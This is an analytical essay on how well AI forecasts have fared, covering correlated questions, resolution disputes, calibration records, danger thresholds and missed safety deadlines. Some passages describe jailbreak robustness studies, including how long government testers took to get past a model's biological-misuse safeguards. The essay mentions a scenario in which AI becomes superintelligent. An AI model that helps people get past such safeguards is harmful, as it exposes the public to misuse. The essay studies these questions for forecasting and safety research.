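Forecasting sites have hundreds of questions about AI, far more than 69, but the calculation assumes that the questions are unrelated, and AI questions often aren't. Many milestones arrive early together if progress speeds up, or late if funding runs out.

If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation r, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for unrelated questions. So n related questions are only as informative as

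n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

unrelated ones. When r is above zero, this effective number never exceeds 1/r, however large n is.

Even a correlation of 0.1 between questions greatly reduces how much information they provide about a forecaster's accuracy. At that correlation, if two events each have a 20 percent chance, learning that one has happened raises the chance of the other to just 28 percent. But 69 such questions provide only as much information as about nine unrelated ones, a thousand provide as much as 9.9, and no number of them can provide more than ten would. Even with an unlimited supply of questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 20 percent every time would typically find that the share of events that happened was about 13 percentage points too high or too low, depending on whether AI progressed quickly or slowly over those few years.

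The value of 0.1 for r is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 0.01, 221 questions are as good as 69 unrelated ones. The real correlation must be higher between two mathematics benchmarks than between a benchmark and a lock. A checker can reduce it by choosing questions from different fields and decades, but questions about the weather, for example, reveal less about someone's judgement of AI. Any record of how well people have forecast AI over a few years has this limitation.

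### When nobody can agree what happened

All these calculations also assume that someone can tell whether each event occurred. The two people who bet on the lock left the meaning of "pick a lock" to an arbiter, so neither knew in advance whether opening it with a strange but non-destructive device would count.

The ruling on whether a strange device counts as picking can change who should take the bet. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that three matching locks with a valid proof exist by the first deadline. If they do, suppose experts have a 50 percent chance of failing to open one by any means, a 30 percent chance of picking one in an ordinary way, and a 20 percent chance of succeeding only with a strange device. If the device counts as picking, Goldhaber wins with probability 0.15 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. If it doesn't, he wins with probability 0.15 × 0.7, or 10.5 percent. The bet breaks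 even at 9.1 percent, so two people who agreed about every physical fact could still disagree about whether to accept it if they expected different rulings. Goldhaber was therefore partly forecasting how Raemon, or a vote of the Lightcone team, would rule.

Mistaken rulings also distort a forecaster's record, especially for unlikely events. If judges get a fraction e of outcomes wrong in each direction, the recorded rate is

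p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If the true rate is 5 percent and one ruling in twenty is wrong, the recorded rate is 9.5 percent. Someone who had correctly said 5 percent every time would seem to have forecast only about half the right rate. This happens because non-events outnumber events 19 to 1, so wrong rulings of "yes" greatly outnumber wrong rulings of "no".

Stricter wording reduces these errors, but it can produce a question that few people care about. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96 percent chance. The question defines matching human intelligence as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96 percent, but they think such a narrow definition means little for policy.

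### What people lose by giving no number

A forecaster persuaded by these arguments might call the lock "very unlikely" instead of giving a number. Under guidelines from 2015, American intelligence analysts use this phrase for anything from 5 to 20 percent, a range that includes both the sceptic's and the believer's estimates. A listener who assumed the middle of the range, 12.5 percent, would accept Goldhaber's side of the bet, and would lose 450 dollars on average if the forecaster had meant 5 percent.

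Vague words have led to much worse decisions. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 percent, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The person who wrote the phrase thought readers would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested whether precise numbers contain real information. It used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers gave percentages for events such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date. The study replaced these percentages with coarser categories like those analysts use, in schemes of seven, three ("low", "moderate" and "high" confidence) or two. The coarser forecasts were consistently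 less accurate, even though coarsening could have improved scores by toning down overconfident answers. This suggests that the volunteers' finer distinctions were not just noise. The loss of accuracy did not depend on extreme forecasts or short time horizons, and a broad range of forecasters could make meaningful distinctions within the categories.

This is strong evidence that percentages for one-off political events are not always false precision, but it is weaker evidence about the lock. The tournament's questions were about elections, economic growth and weapons tests, which have all happened many times in some form, and the project could score the answers within a few years. Nobody has run a similar test on unprecedented inventions. Forecasters who can distinguish a 60 percent chance from a 70 percent chance for an election may not be able to distinguish 10 percent from 20 percent for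 a lock.

Alexander agrees that people should be less sure of their estimates about AI than of their estimates about rockets or elections, but he thinks a number is still the clearest way to express an uncertain opinion. He says a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much someone knows. For example, the chance of heads is 50 percent both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. He also thinks someone who knows nothing about an event should say 50 percent. In the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, Chugg and Masrani (2024) dispute each of his arguments, including his treatment of 50 percent, and want forecasters to state their assumptions. Total ignorance is a bad basis for a probability because the number depends on how the outcomes are divided. Someone who knows nothing about the lock could divide the future into "lock" and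 "no lock" and give the lock a 50 percent chance, or into "brass lock", "steel lock" and "no lock" and give it 67 percent.

Forecasters can avoid much of the dispute by also stating how firmly they hold a number. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends giving a precise estimate and describing how much it is likely to change. Rounding 12 percent to 10 as a sign of modesty introduces an error of one sixth, which carries through every later calculation. These errors compound in a project with many steps. If each of eight steps has an 83 percent chance of success, the whole project has a 23 percent chance, but rounding each step down to 80 percent cuts that to 17 percent. A forecaster could instead say "23 percent, but a week of talking to specialists might move me to 10 or 35".

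People also act on a probability whether or not they state one. Suppose a funder can spend $1 million on a project that would be worth $10 million if it succeeded, so that it breaks even at a 10 percent chance of success. If the funder turns it down because its chances are unknowable, the money goes where it would have gone if the funder had put them below 10 percent.

But the funder doesn't always need a single number. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk from AI is negligible. One of their readers replied that the risk could also be high, so the policies should help in that case too. The funder can also work with a range. If the plausible range is 5 to 20 percent and success would be worth 30 million dollars, the break-even point is 3.3 percent, and the project is worth funding anywhere in the range.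 If success would be worth only 4 million, the break-even point is 25 percent, and the project isn't worth funding. The choice depends on a better estimate only when the break-even point falls inside the range, as it does if success would be worth 10 million. In that case, the funder could pay for the first of Dougherty's steps, the formal physics, and decide about the rest once that is finished.

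## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

How wide the range around a forecast for the lock should be depends partly on how accurate past AI forecasts have been. Enough of them have now resolved to show two kinds of error. Some forecasters consistently expect progress to be faster, or slower, than it turns out to be, and they can correct this by shifting all their estimates in the other direction. Others are overconfident and give ranges so narrow that the answer often falls outside them, sometimes above and sometimes below, so they need to give wider ranges.

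### Benchmark scores

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It recruited them mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the answers. About three-quarters of the forecasters had worked on or studied AI, most of them for five years or less. The group expected fast progress, with half predicting that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

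| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts' score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real bugs in Python projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
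| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath and 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified. It was 20 points too low for Cybench and nearly 13 too low for OSWorld. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it based that on a result of 66.3 percent, which it later corrected upward.

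Several weeks after the survey opened, AI Digest updated the starting scores. By then OpenAI's new model o3 had reached 24 percent on FrontierMath and 72 percent on SWE-bench Verified, so people who answered late were predicting a much smaller rise. A few dozen forecasters explained their reasoning. On Cybench, some ignored the trend and said only that the tasks looked hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well on the benchmark might also be good at real attacks.

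People who forecast two or three years ahead did much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which produced the widely differing estimates of extinction risk, also included short-run questions. Its 169 participants were experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

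| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The result on each of the four questions is two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the questions were unrelated, the four results together would be about 65 times as likely. But a model that gets better at reasoning tends to improve on all four, so the combined evidence for the experts is weaker than that.

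The institute also surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them to predict AI's best 2026 score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent within a few weeks. The forecast was clearly too low, but the size of the error depends on just a few problems. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the four best earlier models had solved one each.

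Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's survey, soon found that one of her own forecasts was too low. She works at METR, which measures AI agents by their "time horizon", the time a human expert would need for tasks that the agent completes about half the time. In January 2026 the longest time horizon on software tasks was about five hours. It had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and growth at that rate would have given somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for a recent speed-up and forecast 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

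The next month METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. At two doublings a year, the horizon would reach about 38 hours by December, close to the top of Cotra's range. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

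That is a revised guess rather than a resolution. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of METR's tasks are long enough to test such a model. Cotra doubted that her colleagues could make enough longer tasks to measure the horizon through the end of the year, so nobody may ever score her January forecast properly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes forecasts its panel made about the same measure, and those could run into the same problem.

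Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent within about a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with events and concluded that AI had progressed at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. For example, it had expected scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. By August 2026 the group had raised its estimate to about 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

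These percentages depend on how the group combined its results. The average over the 15 individual predictions was 75 percent and the median was 84 percent. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the group averaged by category instead, which made its forecasts look worse. The group also found that METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in the group's model but 0.66 times the pace on the graph the group had published, which contained an error.

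### Questions about the world

Forecasts about what companies and the public will do have been too high in some cases and too low in others. AI Digest's median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. AI Digest had told forecasters that revenue was $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI estimates that it was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from Epoch AI's figure, but it grew almost fivefold.

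The same people overestimated public concern. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Javier Prieto, 2023) reports a similar mixture in an earlier contest with prize money, which Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Prieto analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clearly resolved. Metaculus users underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out across all the questions, so an overall average would have hidden both. Prieto doubted that some of the measures are very informative about AI, such as the power of the world's leading supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

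In the institute's tournament, both superforecasters and experts greatly overestimated progress on two technologies that require building new equipment. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both technologies already worked at the time of the forecasts, but the forecasters misjudged how quickly companies would build the equipment and cut its cost.

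### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters expected less change than experts did, both in AI and in climate technology. Their caution made them less accurate about AI benchmarks and more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports. Superforecasters also made the largest underestimates in a contest the researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised on forecasting benchmark scores, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

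Neither group is the better guide in general. A forecaster who expects little change will do well on slow-moving subjects and badly on fast-moving ones, and the lock involves both kinds.

Participants in the institute's tournament did much better than educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

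The institute also checked whether participants who had been accurate on short-run questions held different views about catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so people who disagree about the long-run danger from AI can't settle the matter by comparing their short-run scores.

### OpenAI's danger thresholds

AI Digest's survey also covered danger thresholds, which are levels of hazardous capability that a developer or evaluator declares a model to have reached. Reaching one is a warning rather than a safety milestone. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. Forecasters gave the probability that each rating would go up a level by the end of 2025.

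| Area | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

For the three questions that resolved, the Brier score is

((0.6 − 1)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)²) / 3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3 ≈ 0.26.

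That is slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50 percent every time. But three questions are far too few to show that the forecasters were bad. Even if their probabilities were exactly right, they should have expected a score of about 0.23. If those probabilities were right, all three ratings would have gone up about 12 percent of the time if they were unrelated, and more often if the same improvements in AI raised all of them, as is likely. The score also depends heavily on a single decision by OpenAI, because leaving the weapons rating at medium would have given the forecasters a good score of 0.12.

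The reasons forecasters got the weapons question wrong are more informative than their score. A model met OpenAI's definition of "high" if it either enabled an expert to develop a novel threat or gave people with basic training enough help to create a known kind of weapon. Many forecasters argued that novel threats would be hard for a model to develop, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help, and Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5.2 seems to have done so.

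Specialists have made a similar mistake. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted how language models would affect biological risks in a Forecasting Research Institute study. Epoch AI mentions a 2025 study, apparently the same one, in which both kinds of forecaster drastically underestimated how much models help.

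### Ranges that are too narrow

Comparing a median forecast with the result can't show whether forecasters were overconfident, because checking that requires them to state ranges. A forecaster's 50 percent ranges should contain the answer half the time, and their 90 percent ranges nine times out of ten.

Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, checked 16 questions with numerical answers. The results split evenly, with eight pointing to faster or less safe AI progress than Metaculus had predicted and eight to slower or safer progress. But Metaculus's 50 percent range contained the answer only twice, rather than the expected eight or so times. If the questions were unrelated, well-calibrated forecasters would do that badly about once in 500 attempts. Both successes were on questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a year, which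 Dillon thought were easier because forecasters could mostly extend a trend.

Prieto's results agree with this. When Metaculus users were too optimistic, the result was more likely to be below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. For a well-calibrated forecaster, results should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

Cotra's single forecast is weaker evidence, because she gave a 20 percent chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours, and events with that probability are not rare. If the horizon reaches 100 hours, however, she will have missed by a wide margin in the first year she used that range.

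In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many quantities, he asked for a 90 percent range instead of a best guess. It was too early to grade the answers, so in *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) analysed how they were distributed. In the subtitle, he called his readers "(probably) over-confident".

Disagreement can reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the answer. Suppose 100 people each give a 90 percent range for the same quantity, and no single value lies inside more than 60 of the ranges. Whatever the answer turns out to be, at least 40 people will have missed, when only about ten should. No one can tell which people missed, or whether they guessed too high or too low, until the first of Carlini's dates arrives in 2027.

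### Forecasts between 10 and 30 percent

The lock forecast gives a low probability on a yes-or-no question, so the most relevant record would show how often AI events happen when people give them a 10 to 30 percent chance. Several people have scored yes-or-no forecasts about AI. Goldhaber, who took the lock bet years later, reported an early score for a Metaculus tournament in a presentation that *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises. In 2023, Metaculus reviewed all its AI questions. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) graded machine-learning researchers' predictions of when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as transcribing speech or writing a hit song.

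| Forecasts | Yes-or-no questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, December 2018 to December 2019 (Goldhaber) | Those of 100 questions that had resolved | 0.146 |
| Metaculus users, up to 2021 (Dillon) | 41 | 0.203 |
| Metaculus users, up to 2023 (Metaculus) | 64 | 0.207 |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2016 (Levermore) | 32 | 0.19 |

The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Dillon used the forecast a quarter of the way through the time each question was open, while Metaculus averaged over the whole period, including the last days, when the answer may be obvious. Metaculus also calculates a second forecast that gives more weight to users with good records, which scored 0.182. Metaculus was responding to a claim, based on a smaller set of questions, that its AI forecasts were "near chance". Its reply was sound, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have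 scored worse than 0.207 on those 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time.

Biased forecasts can still get a good Brier score. In the earlier example, the forecaster who gave ten events a 40 percent chance each scored 0.20 when only two happened, better than the 0.24 expected if 40 percent had been right. Dillon found a similar pattern on Metaculus, where the score was almost exactly what perfect calibration would produce, but users had expected about 17.5 of the 41 developments to happen by their deadlines and only 11 did. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions unrelated, the chance of a result that low would be about 2.5 percent. AI questions are related, so the evidence of optimism is weaker than that figure implies.

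Levermore found no such bias. The researchers had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to become feasible within five and a half years, and he judged that 10 had. Multiplying or dividing the time to each forecast date by 1.5 would have worsened their score to 0.26 or 0.27. Some outcomes were debatable, and Levermore's margin of error for the number of feasible tasks was 7 to 15.

Dillon provides the clearest counts for separate bands of probability. Metaculus users had also predicted when 41 other developments would happen, and Dillon grouped these developments by the probability that each would have happened by the time of his analysis.

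| Probability of having happened | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25 to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50 to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 (3 if Metaculus should have resolved one more) |

The shortfall is among the high forecasts, where users were confident that something would happen and it usually didn't. Of the 30 events given less than a 25 percent chance, 3 happened, and that 10 percent rate is plausible for such forecasts. But some of the 30 forecasts were probably below 1 percent and others above 20, and Dillon couldn't separate them. The count is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 83 unrelated questions to show that a forecaster who says 20 percent should be saying 10.

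Levermore's sample has more forecasts in the relevant range, with 20 tasks that the researchers had given between 10 and 49 percent. By his rough estimate, 14 of these were near 15 percent and six near 30, so about four should have succeeded. His totals show that at least two tasks given less than 50 percent did succeed, even if all eight tasks given 50 percent or more also succeeded.

Metaculus drew a calibration chart for its 64 questions, with a 50 percent margin of error around the observed rate in each probability band. About half of the margins included the stated probability, as they should if the forecasts were calibrated. Metaculus claimed only that 64 questions were too few to rule out good calibration.

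Low probabilities also depend on the wording of the question. In the 2016 survey, when researchers had to name the year by which AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song, the median answer was ten years away. When they had to give the probability that it would happen within ten years, the median was 27.5 percent. Levermore compared ten such pairs and found that asking for a probability instead of a year produced a later forecast in five, the same forecast in three and an earlier one in two. So part of the gap between a 20 percent forecast and a 10 percent forecast for the lock could come from the wording.

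### Applying these records to the lock

None of these forecasts was about the invention of a safeguard, so they are only a rough guide to adjusting a forecast for the lock. One crude method is to multiply that forecast by the number of dated events that happened, divided by the number people expected to happen. For Dillon's 41 yes-or-no questions the ratio is 11 to 17.5, which would cut a forecast of 20 percent to about 13 percent. For Levermore's tasks it is 10 to 9, which would raise the same forecast to about 22 percent. Either result is above Goldhaber's break-even point of 9.1 percent. A forecast of 10 percent would fall below that point with Dillon's ratio, to about 6 percent, but stay above it with Levermore's, at about 11 percent.

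Neither ratio fits well. All of Dillon's yes-or-no questions resolved in under a year, half of them within 77 days, while Levermore's covered more than five years. A single ratio would also work for every forecast only if the error were the same at 20 percent as at 80 percent, but in Dillon's date questions most of the shortfall came from the confident forecasts.

Adjusting the forecast for each part of the lock project separately makes more sense. People have often underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks with clear scores, and proving a theorem in Lean is such a task. A forecaster who doubted in 2024 that AI could write an enormous proof by the end of 2026 therefore had reason to be less doubtful. The errors about carbon capture and hydrogen are a reason for more doubt about machining three matching locks, although a workshop can make a lock far more quickly than a company can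 build an industrial plant.

Dillon also noticed that some AI records had not improved, apparently because nobody had tried to beat them. In another case, somebody had met the technical target but had not submitted the result to a journal, which the question required. A forecaster who raises the probability of the lock's proof because AI has improved therefore still needs to estimate separately whether anyone will attempt it.

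The wording matters more for the lock than for OpenAI's weapons rating. There were two ways for the rating to reach "high", and forecasters who concentrated on one of them underestimated the probability. The lock has to meet every condition of the bet, so a forecaster who concentrates on the proof will overestimate the chance of success.

Most hopes about AI safety are harder to score than this. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong pointed out that the AI Futures Project could grade its predictions about benchmarks and revenue, but nobody could grade a prediction that a model would be "aligned", meaning it would reliably pursue the goals its developers intended. The reader hoped that research into the inner workings of models would eventually produce measures of alignment as easy to check as a benchmark score.

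## Whether safety milestones arrive as fast as capability milestones

An image classifier's resistance to deliberate attempts to fool it is one of the few AI safety goals with a score that people can forecast a year ahead. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, included it in his forecasting contest in August 2021, alongside three measures of capability. Between 60 and 70 people took part on Hypermind, a forecasting platform, with a prize fund of $5,000 per benchmark. They predicted what the best published score would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

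The resistance test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as ships and frogs. An attacker changes the pixels of each photograph so slightly that people barely notice, to make the classifier mistake a ship for a frog, for example. The score is the share of photographs that the classifier still classifies correctly.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference |
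|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points above |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points above |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points above |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points below |

Robustness was the only measure in the contest that fell short of the forecasts. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. Others have since cited the contest as a sign that safety research is falling behind.

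One safety benchmark in one year is weak evidence for that conclusion. The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges, but the robustness result fell inside, so it was an ordinary miss. The pattern also depended on the exact deadline. The 50.3 percent result on MATH came out on the day of the deadline, 30 June 2022, and the best score before then was about 7 percent. If Steinhardt had set the deadline a day earlier, the MATH score would have been almost six points below its forecast, a larger shortfall than the one on robustness.

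Steinhardt's review of the second year covered only MATH and MMLU. In 2021 the forecasters had expected a MATH score of 21 percent by June 2023, but the actual score was 69.6 percent. The MMLU score was 86.4 percent, while the median Hypermind forecast in July 2022 was 72.5 percent. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd made much better forecasts that same month. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th. Since some forecasters corrected their expectations after one year of surprises, the surprises of 2022 are poor evidence of a lasting gap between safety and capability. A better way to look for a gap is to compare how fast the scores rose, regardless of what people had expected.

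Robustness does look slow on that comparison. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported 73.7 percent on the CIFAR-10 test in 2024, about seven points more than in 2022. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.4 in those two years, while the odds on MATH more than doubled between June 2022 and June 2023. This may be partly because researchers had moved on to language models, where the equivalent problem is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to provide help its developer trained it to refuse.

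Language models are still not robust in this sense, but attacking them has become harder. In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that it had found jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Its experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, for a model released six months later.

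### What happened to dated safety aims

Unlike benchmarks, which measure gradual progress, the lock bet is about achieving something by a deadline. Several people and organisations have set similar deadlines for AI safety.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that his company aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027 using interpretability methods, which examine a model's inner workings.

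In June 2024, David Dalrymple, who then directed the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research funder ARIA, said he expected jailbreaks to be solved by the end of the year. His prediction prompted the Manifold market *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024). Two other Manifold questions had the same deadline. *Will OpenAI + an AI alignment organization announce a major breakthrough* required a joint announcement by OpenAI and at least one organisation on a list. *Will OpenAI release a technical report on a model* required the model to be designed for alignment research and the report to include interpretability benchmarks.

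ARIA's programme provides two more aims because ARIA changed the plan halfway through. Success originally depended on showing that a "gatekeeper" AI worked in a safety-critical domain, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The gatekeeper would let another AI system act only if the action came with a mathematical safety guarantee. The revised plan, which Ammann set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, is to build open-source tools for AI-assisted verification and demonstrate them in important applications.

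The table below lists technical safety achievements that a named person, a developer, a funder or a forecasting site tied to a deadline between 2024 and 2027. It leaves out danger thresholds, laws and questions about staffing, such as Metaculus' *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI’s Superalignment team*. It also leaves out the lock, because the table is meant to provide cases for comparison.

| Aim | Source and date | Deadline | State in early October 2026 |
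|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment | OpenAI, July 2023 | July 2027 | Open, but OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
| Show a gatekeeper AI working in a safety-critical domain | ARIA, early 2024 | End of 2027 | Replaced by a different aim |
| Solve jailbreaks in principle | Dalrymple, June 2024 | End of 2024 | Missed |
| Announce a major alignment breakthrough with a partner | Manifold, 2024 | End of 2024 | Missed |
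| Publish a report on a model designed for alignment research | Manifold, 2024 | End of 2024 | Missed |
| Reliably detect most model problems through interpretability | Amodei, April 2025 | 2027 | Open |
| Build verification tools and demonstrate them in important applications | Ammann, May 2026 | End of 2027 | Under way |

Three deadlines have passed, and nobody met any of them. With no successes in three cases, Laplace's rule gives a 20 percent chance of success in the next one. Adding four imaginary cases at the 35 percent hit rate of old technology forecasts also gives 20 percent, or 1.4 successes in seven cases. Both estimates happen to match the illustrative forecast for the lock, but three cases can't support much confidence in it. All three had the same deadline, two were about the same company, and no source shows that the people who wrote those two questions expected a yes.

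Three missed safety milestones also don't show that safety advances more slowly than capability. In Dillon's review of yes-or-no questions about AI in general, 11 of 41 developments (27 percent) happened by their deadlines. If safety milestones arrived on time at the same rate, and independently of one another, all three would be missed about 39 percent of the time.

The aims that people abandoned or replaced are more informative. OpenAI's four-year project had two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and a promise of a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Both men left in May 2024, and Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The four years aren't over, and other researchers at OpenAI still work on alignment. But anyone forecasting success in 2023 needed to allow for the chance that the team wouldn't last a year.

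ARIA changed its plan for a different reason. It had planned to give a non-profit 18 million pounds to develop the machine-learning capabilities that the gatekeeper needed. The work was to run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. In an interview published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said commercial models were improving so fast that he expected many of these capabilities to arrive anyway. He thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would be worth selecting, and ARIA cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed.

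Ammann moved the money to the verification tools and gave another reason for the change. The original plan was meant to help build international agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, but the chance of reaching one in time had fallen. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

This may well be a better use of the money, but it makes the programme hard to score. If a funder replaces an aim two years before its deadline, the original never counts as a failure unless someone has recorded its wording. The replacement is also easier to satisfy. Ammann defines success in the narrow sense as "credible proof points" during the programme, and expects other people to build the most consequential applications after it ends. A forecaster could instead use Dalrymple's 2025 example, a formally verified firewall for the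 internet connections of power grids and water systems, and check by the end of 2027 whether one existed.

### One success against every attack

One success is enough to prove that some AI system can solve a problem, so proof becomes more likely as more people put more effort into it. But the same increase in effort to break a safeguard makes it harder to sustain the claim that no attack gets past it, because one successful attack disproves that claim.

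If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance that every attempt fails = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 50 teams each have an independent 5 percent chance of building a system that passes a test, the probability that at least one succeeds is 92 percent. If the teams are instead trying to break a safeguard, with the same chance each, the probability that it survives is only 8 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, but for a safeguard that can increase the harm, because an attacker who succeeds can publish the method for everyone else to use.

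The discussion below Manifold's jailbreak question shows how hard it is to establish that a model resists jailbreaks. In September 2024 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks announced that three models remained unbroken in a jailbreaking competition with about 500 registrants. That was an impressive result, but even if all 500 had made a serious attempt, it would not rule out a 0.6 percent chance of success for each attacker. At that rate, all 500 would fail about 5 percent of the time, since (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, but at least one of a thousand more attackers would almost certainly succeed.

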